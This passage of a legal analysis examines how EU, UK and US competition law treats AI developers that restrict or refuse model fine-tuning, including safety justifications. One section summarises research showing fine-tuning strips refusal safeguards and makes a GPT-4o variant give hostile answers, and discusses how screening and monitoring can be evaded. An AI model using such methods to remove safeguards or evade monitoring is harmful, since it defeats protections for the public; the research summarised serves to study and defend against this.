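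Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press). The objection is reasonable on price, since *Android Auto* allows a fair charge. The Commission answered that Meta had charged nothing before the ban and that competitors could not afford the new fee.

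The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has since published the full decision, in which it rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission has not made a final finding of abuse, and there seems to be no ruling yet on an appeal.

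The Commission took just under eight months from Meta's ban to issue its order, which is fast for an antitrust case. A similar order about tuning would come late in the life of a model that the developer replaces after a year. It would also be harder to write if the excluded firm had never had access to tuning because, unlike in Meta's case, there would be no earlier terms to restore.

### The Digital Markets Act

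The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on large companies, called gatekeepers, for particular services that the Commission has designated. Unlike under Article 102, the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case. The Act lists the kinds of service it can cover, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not on the list, and as of December 2026 no designation seems to cover selling access to a model or the ability to customize it.

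The Act can still affect AI by regulating the services around it. In July 2026 the Commission gave Google binding instructions on how to treat competing AI assistants on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. An assistant such as ChatGPT might one day qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, but the Act's duties would then apply to the assistant, not to OpenAI's tuning service.

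The EU's gatekeeper rules could apply more directly to cloud computing. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, through which customers tune several companies' models, as gatekeeper services. Gatekeepers may not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them. If that duty covered a cloud tuning service, it would partly address the contract-review firm's fear of revealing its plans, but it wouldn't entitle the firm to an invitation.

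### Two routes in the UK

The UK's Chapter II prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, has almost the same wording as Article 102. UK courts and the CMA must follow EU judgments from before 2021, including *Bronner*, *Magill*, *IMS Health* and *Microsoft*, unless they have a good reason to depart from them. They may consider later judgments, such as *Android Auto* and the Court of Justice's ruling in *Google Shopping*, but need not follow them.

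An excluded firm could also cite *Purple Parking* (2011), an English High Court case. Heathrow airport ran its own valet parking business and tried to move competing operators away from the terminal forecourts while its own stayed there. The court found this to be an abuse. It treated the case as one of discrimination, so the competitors did not need to prove that the forecourts were indispensable. A developer that tunes models for everyone except its rivals would be in a position much like Heathrow's.

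The second route is the strategic market status regime, which took effect in January 2025. The CMA can designate a company for a particular digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in it and a position of strategic significance. The company's turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can impose conduct requirements tailored to that company, such as a ban on discriminating between users or favouring its own products. It can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching them.

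A conduct requirement would suit a dispute over customization better than a lawsuit would, because the CMA could set terms in advance and revise them as models change. But the CMA would first have to find that the developer's market power is entrenched, which means looking at least five years ahead. That is hard when the lead in selling models to companies changes hands so quickly.

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Google's search designation includes the AI-written answers in its results but not the Gemini assistant. No designation seems to cover access to an AI model or the right to tune one.

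### How the results differ from US law

The table assumes that the developer is dominant in the EU and UK columns and has monopoly power in the US one.

| Test case | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation only | Probably lawful | Open to challenge if the service is for outsiders | Probably lawful unless the developer discriminates against rivals |
| Withdrawal | Unlawful only in narrow circumstances | Probably unlawful without a justification | Probably unlawful without a justification |
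| No-rivals condition | Probably lawful for new customers | Probably unlawful without a justification | Uncertain, but *Purple Parking* helps the rival |

Cutting off an existing customer has been legally risky in Europe since 1974, when the Court of Justice found that Commercial Solvents had committed an abuse. The company had supplied an Italian firm, Zoja, with a chemical for making a tuberculosis drug, then stopped after deciding to make the drug itself. The European Commission still lists cutting off an existing customer that competes downstream as a possible abuse, provided the customer placed ordinary orders and followed normal commercial practice. A customer that broke the developer's safety rules would lose that protection.

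An EU claimant also doesn't have to show that the developer lost money by refusing, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that the refusal was immediately profitable, as it could under *Novell*. A firm that keeps ordinary access and loses only tuning can still complain, because worsening access can be abusive, as can refusing it completely. Windsurf's loss of ordinary access to Claude in 2025 would still have been a borderline case, since Anthropic's estimated share that year was only 40 percent.

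Meta has had opposite results with two similar rules against rivals. US courts accepted Facebook's 2013 rule against apps that copied its core functions, at least for apps it had not dealt with before. In Europe, the Commission provisionally treated WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots as an abuse, though partly because Meta had previously let them in. If a developer had always excluded rivals from tuning its models, a challenge to that rule would test whether *Android Auto* goes as far as the Commission's guidelines suggest. The judgment's wording favours the rival, because Enel had never had access either.

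If a developer offers tuning by invitation only, its silence toward firms it hasn't invited could create more legal risk in Europe than in the US. The European Commission lists unclear terms, slow answers and delayed negotiations as ways to restrict access abusively. It also cites the 2023 *Superleague* case, in which football's governing bodies ran their own competitions and had discretion to block new ones without clear criteria. A developer that decides which firms are safe while competing with some of them has a similar conflict of interest. But a court might not apply the case to the developer, because it controls only its own service, while football's governing bodies make rules for a whole sport.

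A developer that sells no legal tool has no downstream product to protect when it prefers one legal start-up to another. Article 102 also prohibits a dominant supplier from treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. In *MEO* (2018), a case about royalties paid by Portuguese television companies, the Court of Justice required evidence that the difference in treatment could distort competition between the customers. It also noted that a supplier outside their market usually has no reason to drive any of them out. The contract-review firm would have a better claim if the developer owned a stake in the start-up it preferred.

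## When does safety justify turning a customer away?

Safety can justify turning a customer away over what it might do with a tuned model, but not over what it sells. Tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. Courts in the US and the EU accept safety as a reason for some restrictions, but they have rejected safety arguments when a company's own conduct contradicted them.

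### How training weakens safeguards

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarizes the early experiments. In one, Lermen and Rogers-Smith tuned several open-weight models, including three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, on harmful examples. The original models had refused every unsafe instruction, while the tuned ones refused about 1 percent. Another group removed GPT-4's safeguards by tuning it on 340 examples. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, so keeping weights private doesn't protect a model if outsiders can train it.

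Harmless data can weaken safeguards too, though usually less. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings of severe effects from as few as 100 harmless examples, and the contract-review firm might use 300 clauses.

In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on a standard collection of school maths problems and then tested how they handled unsafe requests. Ordinary adapter training made both models substantially less safe, although training on harmful data did more damage. The researchers' explanation is that learning a new task also changes the parts of the model that produce refusals. *DataShield* (2026) describes the mechanism as still poorly explored.

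The damage can also spread beyond the subject of the training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also mentions an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

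Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small or old models. They show that the danger exists, but they are weak evidence of how much reinforcement fine-tuning would reduce the safeguards of GPT-5 or a newer flagship. The harm also depends on what the model can do. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests but knows little about pathogens is not much help to someone who wants to make one.

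Refusing a malicious customer also achieves less if the customer can train another model instead. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight models of any of the seven developers whose published weights it listed in late 2025, including OpenAI and Google. If the best open-weight models are about four months behind, a refusal withholds only the capabilities that a newer closed model has and they lack. This supports caution with the newest flagship but gives little support for restricting a model from August 2025.

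### What milder measures catch

A developer that runs the training on its own servers can control the danger without refusing anyone. It can screen the training data, change the training method, test the finished model and monitor its use.

Screening works best on openly harmful examples, which toxicity detectors can find. Harmless-looking examples can pass these detectors and still make the model less safe. *DataShield* and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* propose ways to identify the most damaging examples so that a developer could remove them before training. But the customer may lose useful data. Earlier research found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most harm, and useful documents such as contracts often contain numbered lists.

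The developer can instead limit how training changes the safeguards. *RefusalGuard* describes a method that restricts changes to the model's refusal mechanism. In the maths test, models trained this way stayed much safer than models trained the ordinary way, and still performed well. If the method works on large models, a developer could apply it to every customer without asking who they are.

Testing the tuned model can catch damage that screening missed, but only if the test is large enough. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 relevant questions. A test with 500 of these questions would miss the problem 61 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 500), and reducing that to 5 percent would take about 3,000 questions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that safety scores can change surprisingly with trivial differences in the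 training setup, so one good result is not very reassuring.

A developer also has to test whether fine-tuning has made the model more dangerous. Microsoft automatically evaluates every reinforcement fine-tuning job at regular intervals, but it uses the customer's validation data. For the contract-review firm, that would measure whether the model was getting better at reviewing clauses, not whether it had become more likely to help build a weapon.

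Monitoring lets a developer notice suspicious requests and switch off a model, which nobody can do once a customer has downloaded the weights. But it often catches misuse only after the model has answered, and a single answer might be enough to do harm. Some customers will also resist it. Law firms may not want a developer's staff reading their clients' contracts, although an automatic filter that blocks any answer unrelated to contracts would reduce the need for staff to read them.

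In a hypothetical example, malicious customers make 100 attempts to misuse tuning. Screening stops 70, testing catches half of the other 30, and monitoring stops 60 percent of the remaining 15, so six succeed. A developer could accept that rate for contract review, where misuse is unlikely and would do limited harm, but might reasonably reject it for a model trained on virus data. The calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, but someone skilled enough to get past screening may also be good at evading monitoring.

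### Safety as a reason in US law

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself is too dangerous for an industry. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that pressure to offer the lowest fee would lead to inferior work, making structures needlessly expensive and endangering the public. The trial court had made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need one. The Court reasoned that many products can cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous ones would practically repeal the Sherman Act.

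That case was about an agreement among competitors. The Court distinguished it from a single seller's refusal to negotiate a price until he understands what the customer needs, and said antitrust law does not reach individual decisions of that kind. A developer that asks the contract-review firm about its plans before offering to tune a model is in a similar position. But the Court was not discussing a monopolist, so a developer with monopoly power could not rely on this passage alone.

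A more recent case is the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, from 2023. Apple let people install iPhone apps only through its own App Store, and Epic, a games company, wanted to open a competing store. The court went through four steps:

1. Epic had to show that the restriction substantially harmed competition. It succeeded.
2. Apple had to give a genuine reason that benefits competition. It cited security and privacy, among other reasons.
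3. Epic had to show that Apple could achieve much the same benefit with a substantially less restrictive rule. It failed.
4. The court then had to weigh the harm against the benefit. It accepted the trial judge's view that the benefit was large enough.

The Ninth Circuit accepted security as a reason for keeping the iPhone closed because buyers want it. In surveys, 50 to 62 percent of iPhone users and 76 to 89 percent of iPad users said security and privacy were important to their purchase. Buyers could choose between a closed iPhone and more open Android phones, which increased competition between phone makers.

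An AI developer can argue that a restriction makes its service more attractive if customers prefer a supplier with a good safety record. A bank, for example, might not want to buy from a developer whose tuned models had helped criminals. The argument is harder to make when the restriction protects people who aren't customers. If a tuned model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, and some buyers would prefer a model with fewer refusals. The developer would have to explain how protecting the public makes its service more attractive, or risk making the kind of argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

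As an alternative, Epic proposed the system Apple already used on Mac computers, which scans software automatically and warns users about anything unscanned. On the iPhone, Apple also had people review apps. A reviewer might reject a tic-tac-toe game for requesting access to the camera and health data, a request that a malware scan could miss. The Ninth Circuit required an alternative to be "virtually as effective" without significantly higher cost, and Epic had not shown that scanning alone met that standard.

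The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticized this standard as relatively onerous for plaintiffs. It would be even harder on a firm that a developer refuses to let tune a model. The firm would have to prove that screening, testing and monitoring are nearly as safe as refusal, even though the developer holds most of the test results. If those safeguards let six of 100 attempted misuses succeed, that might be too many, because refusal would have stopped all 100.

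However, Apple reviewed apps from any developer that submitted one, so its success in court supports checking every applicant carefully more than it supports inviting only selected firms. The Ninth Circuit also allowed the trial judge to accept that Apple deserved payment for its technology but reject this as an explanation for a 30 percent commission. A judge could likewise agree that safety justifies strict limits on tuning for virology but find that it does not explain why the contract-review firm was turned away.

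Those steps apply to restrictions in contracts. A plain refusal to deal is easier to defend, because under the Facebook decisions the plaintiff must show that the monopolist had no conceivable reason except to drive out a competitor. Many refusals will therefore never get the scrutiny that Apple's rules did.

### How Kodak's reasons failed

*Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992) shows how a court can recognize a pretext. Kodak limited the supply of spare parts to independent repair firms after they began servicing its copiers. It said it wanted to protect the quality of repairs. The US Supreme Court doubted this and let the case go to trial, partly because Kodak still sold parts to owners who repaired their own copiers and could botch a repair as easily as an independent firm could.

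Kodak lost, and on appeal it relied on its patents and copyrights. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit presumed that protecting such rights was a legitimate reason to refuse a sale, but held that evidence of pretext could overcome the presumption. Kodak had withheld both patented and unpatented parts and had not been thinking about its patents at the time, according to *The Strategic Use of Licensing*, a chapter of a joint report by the US Department of Justice and the FTC. The repair firms kept their $72 million award.

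Three years later, in a similar case, the Federal Circuit refused to consider a patent owner's motives. Almost all the experts who discussed the two decisions at a government hearing disliked a test based on motive. One of them argued that wanting to protect the return on research is practically the same as wanting to earn more by excluding competitors. The US Department of Justice and the FTC said they focus on the effect of a refusal, although intent may help them interpret the facts. Sakkopoulos (2025) considers the law on refusals to license unsettled since *Trinko* and *linkLine*.

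The objection to guessing at motives is sound, but much of the evidence against Kodak did not require it. Kodak sold parts to owners who repaired their own machines, which was inconsistent with a concern about quality, and its refusal to sell parts extended to unpatented ones, which a concern about patents could not explain. A court could compare a developer's stated reason with its conduct in the same way. If a developer tells the contract-review firm that tuning is too dangerous and then tunes the same model for six other legal companies, the contradiction matters regardless of what its managers believed.

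### Hilti and the AI Act

The main EU case on safety as a reason for exclusion involved Hilti, which made nail guns and the cartridges that power them, and would not supply cartridges without its own nails. Two competing nail makers complained, and the European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). Hilti argued that its competitors' nails were dangerous and that it had a duty of care toward users. The EU's lower court upheld the fine in a 1991 judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII.

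The court pointed out that the UK, where the dispute arose, had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never approached those authorities. The court held that it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to eliminate products it considers dangerous or inferior. The authorities could have banned the nails if they had agreed with Hilti, and Hilti would have found it hard to keep making the accusation if they hadn't.

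The Commission also had evidence that safety was not Hilti's main concern. Hilti had never written to the nail makers about the supposed danger or taken basic steps to warn users. It had told its salesmen not to put criticism of the nails' safety in writing. It produced no independent studies from the time of its refusals, and one of the technical reports it submitted dated from January 1989, more than a year after the Commission fined it. The Commission argued that even on the reading most favourable to Hilti, the evidence could not justify excluding the nails from every kind of use.

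The extract on Lexploria, a legal research site, shows that Hilti appealed only on the market definition and the burden of proof. The appeal therefore left the court's reasoning on safety unchanged.

*Hilti* may not apply to a developer that refuses to tune its own model. Hilti was trying to keep other companies' nails off the market, whereas the developer is deciding who may alter something it made and still runs. If a customer had asked Hilti to modify a nail gun so that it could fire without touching a wall, Hilti could have refused without first getting a ruling from the authorities. Under the *Android Auto* judgment, a threat to a platform's security can also justify refusing access.

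The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the developer another argument because it imposes safety duties on developers, whereas Hilti had no comparable duties for its competitors' nails. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a threat to public health. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

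The Act largely leaves the choice of safety measures to the developer, so these duties do not settle who gets to tune a model. They would support tight control over training on dangerous biology, but they are much less relevant to the contract-review firm, since a bad opinion on a liability clause is not a systemic risk. In *Hilti*, the court refused to let a company's own interpretation of product liability law take precedence over competition law. It might be equally sceptical of a developer that reads the AI Act as requiring it to turn away rivals.

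A developer's refusal looks more sincere if the developer also tells the regulator that tuning is a serious danger. If it mentions the danger only in letters to rejected competitors, its position resembles Hilti's. The analysis changes if a government orders the exclusion.

### A test for refusals on safety grounds

No court seems to have set out a test for when a developer may refuse customization on safety grounds. The six conditions proposed below are based on these cases and are stricter for developers than current US law.

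1. The developer can name a specific danger and has evidence that tuning this model increases it.
2. Its criteria for admitting customers concern that danger, for example what they will train on and who will have access to the result.
3. It applies the same criteria to rivals, to companies it has invested in and to its own product teams.
4. No milder measure would control the danger nearly as well at a reasonable cost.
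5. It gives its reason when it refuses, and the timing follows the evidence of danger, not the launch of a competing product.
6. It reviews the restriction as models, safeguards and the available alternatives change.

The same criteria can produce different results for a developer's own teams and for outside firms, because the developer's staff may train a model on a closed internal system where a mistake harms nobody outside. That difference disappears once the team's product goes on sale. If the developer tunes its newest model for a contract tool that it sells to law firms, the public faces much the same danger as if a rival had done so. The developer should then be able to show that its own model went through the tests it would require of the rival's.

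The condition on milder measures is the hardest to apply, because US and EU law place the burden of proof on different parties. In *Epic v. Apple* the plaintiff had to prove that an alternative would work, while the Commission expects a dominant company to justify its own conduct. The EU approach suits tuning better, since the developer has the test results and a rejected firm can't run the tests itself. How well an alternative has to work should depend on the harm. A measure that stops 94 percent of misuse is enough for contract review but may be too little for virology.

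A missing or late explanation should count as evidence of pretext but not as proof, because safety staff in a hurry may be right and still explain themselves badly. If they were right, the developer should be able to produce internal test results or messages from before the refusal, which Hilti could not do.

### GPT-5, Windsurf and an invented biology firm

Microsoft gives no reason in its documentation for restricting GPT-5 tuning, so outsiders who rely on the documentation can't tell whether the restriction meets even the first condition. The same service offers reinforcement fine-tuning of the older o4-mini without an invitation, which means the method alone can't be the problem. GPT-5 is more capable, though, and starting carefully would have been reasonable.

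That reason has weakened now that open-weight models have caught up with GPT-5. A published explanation might still change the assessment. For example, if OpenAI had found that training GPT-5 on biology data made it much more willing to answer dangerous questions, that would justify restricting training on biology data, but not on contract clauses. If the real constraint is a shortage of engineers or computing power, Microsoft may have a good defence, but not one based on safety.

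The cut-off of Windsurf's ordinary access is easier to classify because Anthropic cited a shortage of computing power and its reluctance to supply OpenAI, not safety. A court would ask whether the shortage was real and why Windsurf was among the customers that lost capacity. If Anthropic now said it had acted for safety, that explanation would deserve as little weight as a technical report written after the fine.

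Refusals in biology are harder to judge because the danger is greater. In this invented case, a firm with 12 employees wants to tune a model to design enzymes for laundry detergent. The developer refuses, citing the risk of biological weapons, but approves a competitor with 4,000 employees that makes the same kind of product. Whether the refusal is justified depends on facts that the small firm may not know:

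| What the developer's records show | Is the refusal justified? |
|---|---|
| The small firm's staff share one password, while the competitor controls each person's access | Yes, until the small firm fixes the problem |
| The small firm's training data include dangerous viruses, while the competitor's cover only enzymes | Probably, unless the firm can leave the viruses out |
| Both firms have similar data and equally good security | No |
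| After approving the competitor, the developer discovered that enzyme data weaken the model's safeguards | Only if it also retests or suspends the competitor's model |

A larger company may have a biosafety officer and an outside auditor, and the developer can legitimately ask about both. But if the developer accepts an audit from the larger company as proof of good security, it should tell the small firm that it needs an audit and accept one from it too. If the developer also owned part of the larger company, it would need especially good evidence for treating the two differently.

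### Should the criteria be secret?

Developers have good reason to keep some of their criteria secret. If a developer announced that it rejects any training file with more than 2 percent of text about toxins, a malicious applicant would submit one with 1.9 percent. Banks keep the details of their fraud detection private for the same reason. A detailed rejection letter could also teach the applicant what to hide next time. In biology, a full description of the danger might itself help someone who wants to cause harm.

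The argument against secrecy is that a firm given only "safety" as the reason for its rejection can't tell whether the developer found a real problem or wanted to slow down a competitor. In *Hilti*, the Commission treated secrecy as a sign of bad faith. It argued that Hilti had made itself the sole judge of which nails were compatible while withholding the information others needed to check its standards. The court did not base its conclusion on that point, but the objection applies to any company that judges its competitors by undisclosed rules.

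Developers can resolve most of this conflict by keeping their exact thresholds and detection methods private while publishing their general requirements, such as a verified identity, a stated purpose and controlled access. Publishing these requirements does little to help someone evade detection. Safety is also a poor reason for keeping commercial criteria secret, because knowing whether a developer turns away its competitors does not help a terrorist.

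An authority with access to all the decisions could look for patterns that no single applicant can see. Suppose a developer rejects 30 percent of its applicants. If it treated ten rivals like everyone else, it would reject eight or more of them only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the authority would have good reason to ask for an explanation if it saw eight rejections. But vetted tiers are small, and a developer may have only three rivals among its applicants. Even if it treated them like everyone else, it would reject at least two of them about 22 percent of the time, so the authority would have to examine the reasons for each refusal.

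## What if developers exclude together, or the government asks them to?

Developers that agree with each other to exclude a customer run a much greater risk under US law than a developer that refuses that customer alone. There seems to be no documented case of AI developers jointly barring a firm from customizing a model. A government order to exclude a firm usually protects a developer from antitrust claims, but a request gives much weaker protection and mere approval gives almost none.

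### Why an agreement changes the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies don't need monopoly power to break it. A developer with 9 percent of the market can normally turn the contract-review firm away for any reason. But if it promises a competing developer that it will turn the firm away, both developers can be liable. Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Chapter I prohibition also cover agreements between companies that aren't dominant.

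A firm that one developer rejects can usually try another, unless the developers have agreed to exclude the same firms. Suppose three developers each reject 30 percent of applicants, and their decisions are unrelated. All three would reject the same applicant 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they followed a single list, that would rise to 30 percent. Even without an agreement, developers would often reject the same applicants for the same reasons, so the true difference would be smaller, but a shared list still spreads one developer's mistake to all of them.

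A group boycott is an agreement not to deal with a particular firm. US courts condemn some boycotts without asking what harm they did. They judge the others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

The Supreme Court took the strict approach in *Klor's* (1959). Klor's was a small appliance shop next door to a branch of the department store chain Broadway-Hale. It alleged that the chain and several manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, had agreed that the manufacturers would not supply it, or would supply it only on worse terms. The defendants replied that shoppers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops. The Court rejected this defence, holding that a boycott is not acceptable just because its victim is too small to matter to the economy. If developers jointly excluded the contract-review firm and then pointed to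 ten other good contract-review tools, the firm could cite *Klor's* in reply.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) narrowed the strict rule. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The retailer could still buy from the cooperative but no longer shared in its profits. The Court reasoned that such cooperatives lower their members' costs and need rules to work, so it would not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something retailers needed to compete. In 1998 the Court added that the strict rule applies only to agreements among direct competitors, so courts judge a deal between one supplier and one customer to shut out a third firm by its effects.

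### Shared lists and shared criteria

If three developers that all sell coding agents drew up a list of coding-tool companies and agreed not to tune models for any of them, the agreement would be close to the one in *Klor's*, and calling it a safety measure would probably not make it legal. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a scheme in which dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court said the scheme would be illegal even if the copying was also illegal, because a private group may not set up its own system for punishing offenders.

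A list of customers that had forged their identity documents would be easier to defend. In 1925 the Supreme Court let cement makers exchange information that helped them avoid fraudulent orders. Developers are safest if they share the facts, such as that an account used forged papers, and then decide separately how to respond.

Even so, companies seem wary of such exchanges. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's director testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. His testimony makes a secret common list less likely, although he had an interest in stressing the problem. The article favours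 an exemption, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors of a bill that would create one.

If the developers did start sharing such information, it could also harm honest application companies. If the contract-review firm trained a small open-weight model on a frontier model's answers, the developer could record this as distillation, and the firm might lose ordinary access to several models. A shared record would therefore need to describe what the firm did, not just label it a distiller, and the firm would need a way to correct errors.

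Common vetting criteria are less risky than a common list, and they could help small firms. In the invented example, the contract-review firm paid $60,000 for a review. Applying separately to three developers would cost it $180,000, compared with $60,000 for one audit that all three accepted. A court would probably weigh that saving against any harm. But if the developers agreed to reject every applicant whose product competes with any of theirs, they would be coordinating the no-rivals condition, which would not produce a similar saving.

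Competitors can also use a safety test to carry out a boycott. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas heater manufacturer alleged that an industry association had twice refused it a safety seal without using objective tests, and that gas companies would not supply gas for heaters without the seal. Competing manufacturers took part in the association's decisions. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The alleged refusal to supply gas mattered as much as the unfair test, because a manufacturer that lacked only the seal could still have tried to persuade customers that its heaters were safe.

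Similar behaviour by itself doesn't prove an agreement. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide separately to turn away competing toolmakers, they may harm those toolmakers as much as an agreement would, but section 1 does not apply. A plaintiff would need evidence that the developers had coordinated, such as messages between them or a decision that made sense for one only if the others did the same.

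### Did Project Glasswing's partners exclude anyone?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It did not release the model publicly because attackers could use it too. The programme, Project Glasswing, included named partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations. In June, Anthropic admitted another 150 in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The programme lets participants use the model but does not give them the right to customize it.

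Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing could violate section 1. She sees it as joint action by powerful companies, and warns that courts might treat it as a "concerted refusal to deal". Google could repair its browser before makers of competing browsers had the same chance, and CrowdStrike had access to the model while smaller security companies did not. Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were not among the partners either. Singh also notes that outsiders did not know how Anthropic decided which companies maintain critical infrastructure.

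Singh has identified a real competitive advantage, but the public evidence fits one supplier choosing its customers better than a conspiracy among those customers. Anthropic owned the model and decided who got it. Nothing public shows that the partners voted on admissions or agreed with one another to keep anyone out. The June expansion also makes a conspiracy among the first members less likely. However, Anthropic did not name the new members, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them compete with the first ones.

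Each partner presumably has a contract with Anthropic, and section 1 covers contracts between a supplier and its customer. But agreeing to use a model is different from agreeing that others may not. The outcome would depend on facts that are not public:

| What the records might show | How a US court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alone picked the partners | As one company's choice of customers, which is usually lawful |
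| Anthropic promised a security company not to admit its main competitor | By its effects on competition |
| Several security companies jointly persuaded Anthropic to keep out a competitor | Possibly as a boycott to condemn outright |
| Anthropic and Google agreed which security companies could use their models | Possibly as a boycott to condemn outright, because both develop models |

Google is a Glasswing partner and also competes with Anthropic. The two companies can discuss a flaw that Mythos found in Google's browser without much antitrust risk. But if they discussed which customers Google should admit to its own security models, that would be an exchange between competing suppliers.

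Singh is also concerned that partners share sensitive information and best practices, which could lead them to behave alike in other ways. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives the partners some protection, because it lets companies exchange information about security flaws for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. It does not cover discussions of prices or product plans. The protection may also lapse soon, since a stopgap measure extends it only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

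In a customization programme with the same structure, an excluded firm's claim would also depend on who chose the participants. If Anthropic itself picked the 50 companies allowed to tune Mythos, an excluded firm would have to rely on the law on one company's refusal to deal, under which claims are hard to win. If those 50 companies could veto new applicants, a firm they rejected would have a much stronger claim.

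### Orders, requests and approval

In June 2026 the US government became involved in choosing who could use new models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes three kinds of involvement:

- **An order.** The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline.
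- **A request.** At the administration's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, of whom there were about 20.
- **Approval.** On 26 June the administration allowed Anthropic to make Mythos 5 available again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

All three concerned use of the models, and none dealt with customization.

A binding order gives developers the strongest protection. A developer that excludes a customer because the law requires it has not agreed with a competitor to do so, and US courts rarely hold a company liable for obeying a valid federal order. However, the order protects only the conduct it requires. An order about foreign nationals would not excuse two developers that agreed to drop an American contract-review firm. A European authority might not accept a US order as a defense either, because the EU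 exception for conduct compelled by law is narrow.

If officials only ask, a developer still has a choice, and antitrust law still applies to what it chooses. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had created a formal procedure for approving such programmes and the companies had not used it.

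OpenAI probably needed little protection from liability under section 1, because it was limiting its own model and there is no evidence that it agreed with a competitor on which customers to choose. The government's request would matter more if OpenAI and Anthropic had met and settled on the same 20 customers. They could cite the request as evidence of their motive, but the 1940 decision suggests that it would not make their agreement lawful. A formal alternative is a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which the government authorizes and supervises. Companies that join one have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do within the agreement.

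Approval protects a developer least, because permission to serve one group does not require the developer to refuse everyone else. If officials had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to any infrastructure company, and Anthropic had left out one that competed with it, the approval would not be the reason for the omission. But if officials limited the release to named companies, the approval would also be an order not to serve anyone else.

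It can be hard to tell whether the developer or the government excluded a firm. Suppose OpenAI sends officials 30 names and they strike out ten. The government is responsible for those ten exclusions. But if OpenAI never submitted the name of a competing toolmaker, OpenAI excluded it, even though the public sees only a list of government-approved customers. A developer should therefore keep a record of which customers it proposed and why.

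Congresswoman Lori Trahan criticized the administration for deciding company by company who gets access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection also matters to rejected firms, because a firm excluded by an official probably has no antitrust claim against the developer, and it is unclear whom it could ask for a reason.

### The slowdown lawsuit and the exemption

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, alleging that they had agreed to slow the development of AI. The consumers argue that slower progress makes their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The lawsuit is not about excluding customers, but it shows how plaintiffs can challenge a joint safety measure without claiming that the safety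 concerns are false.

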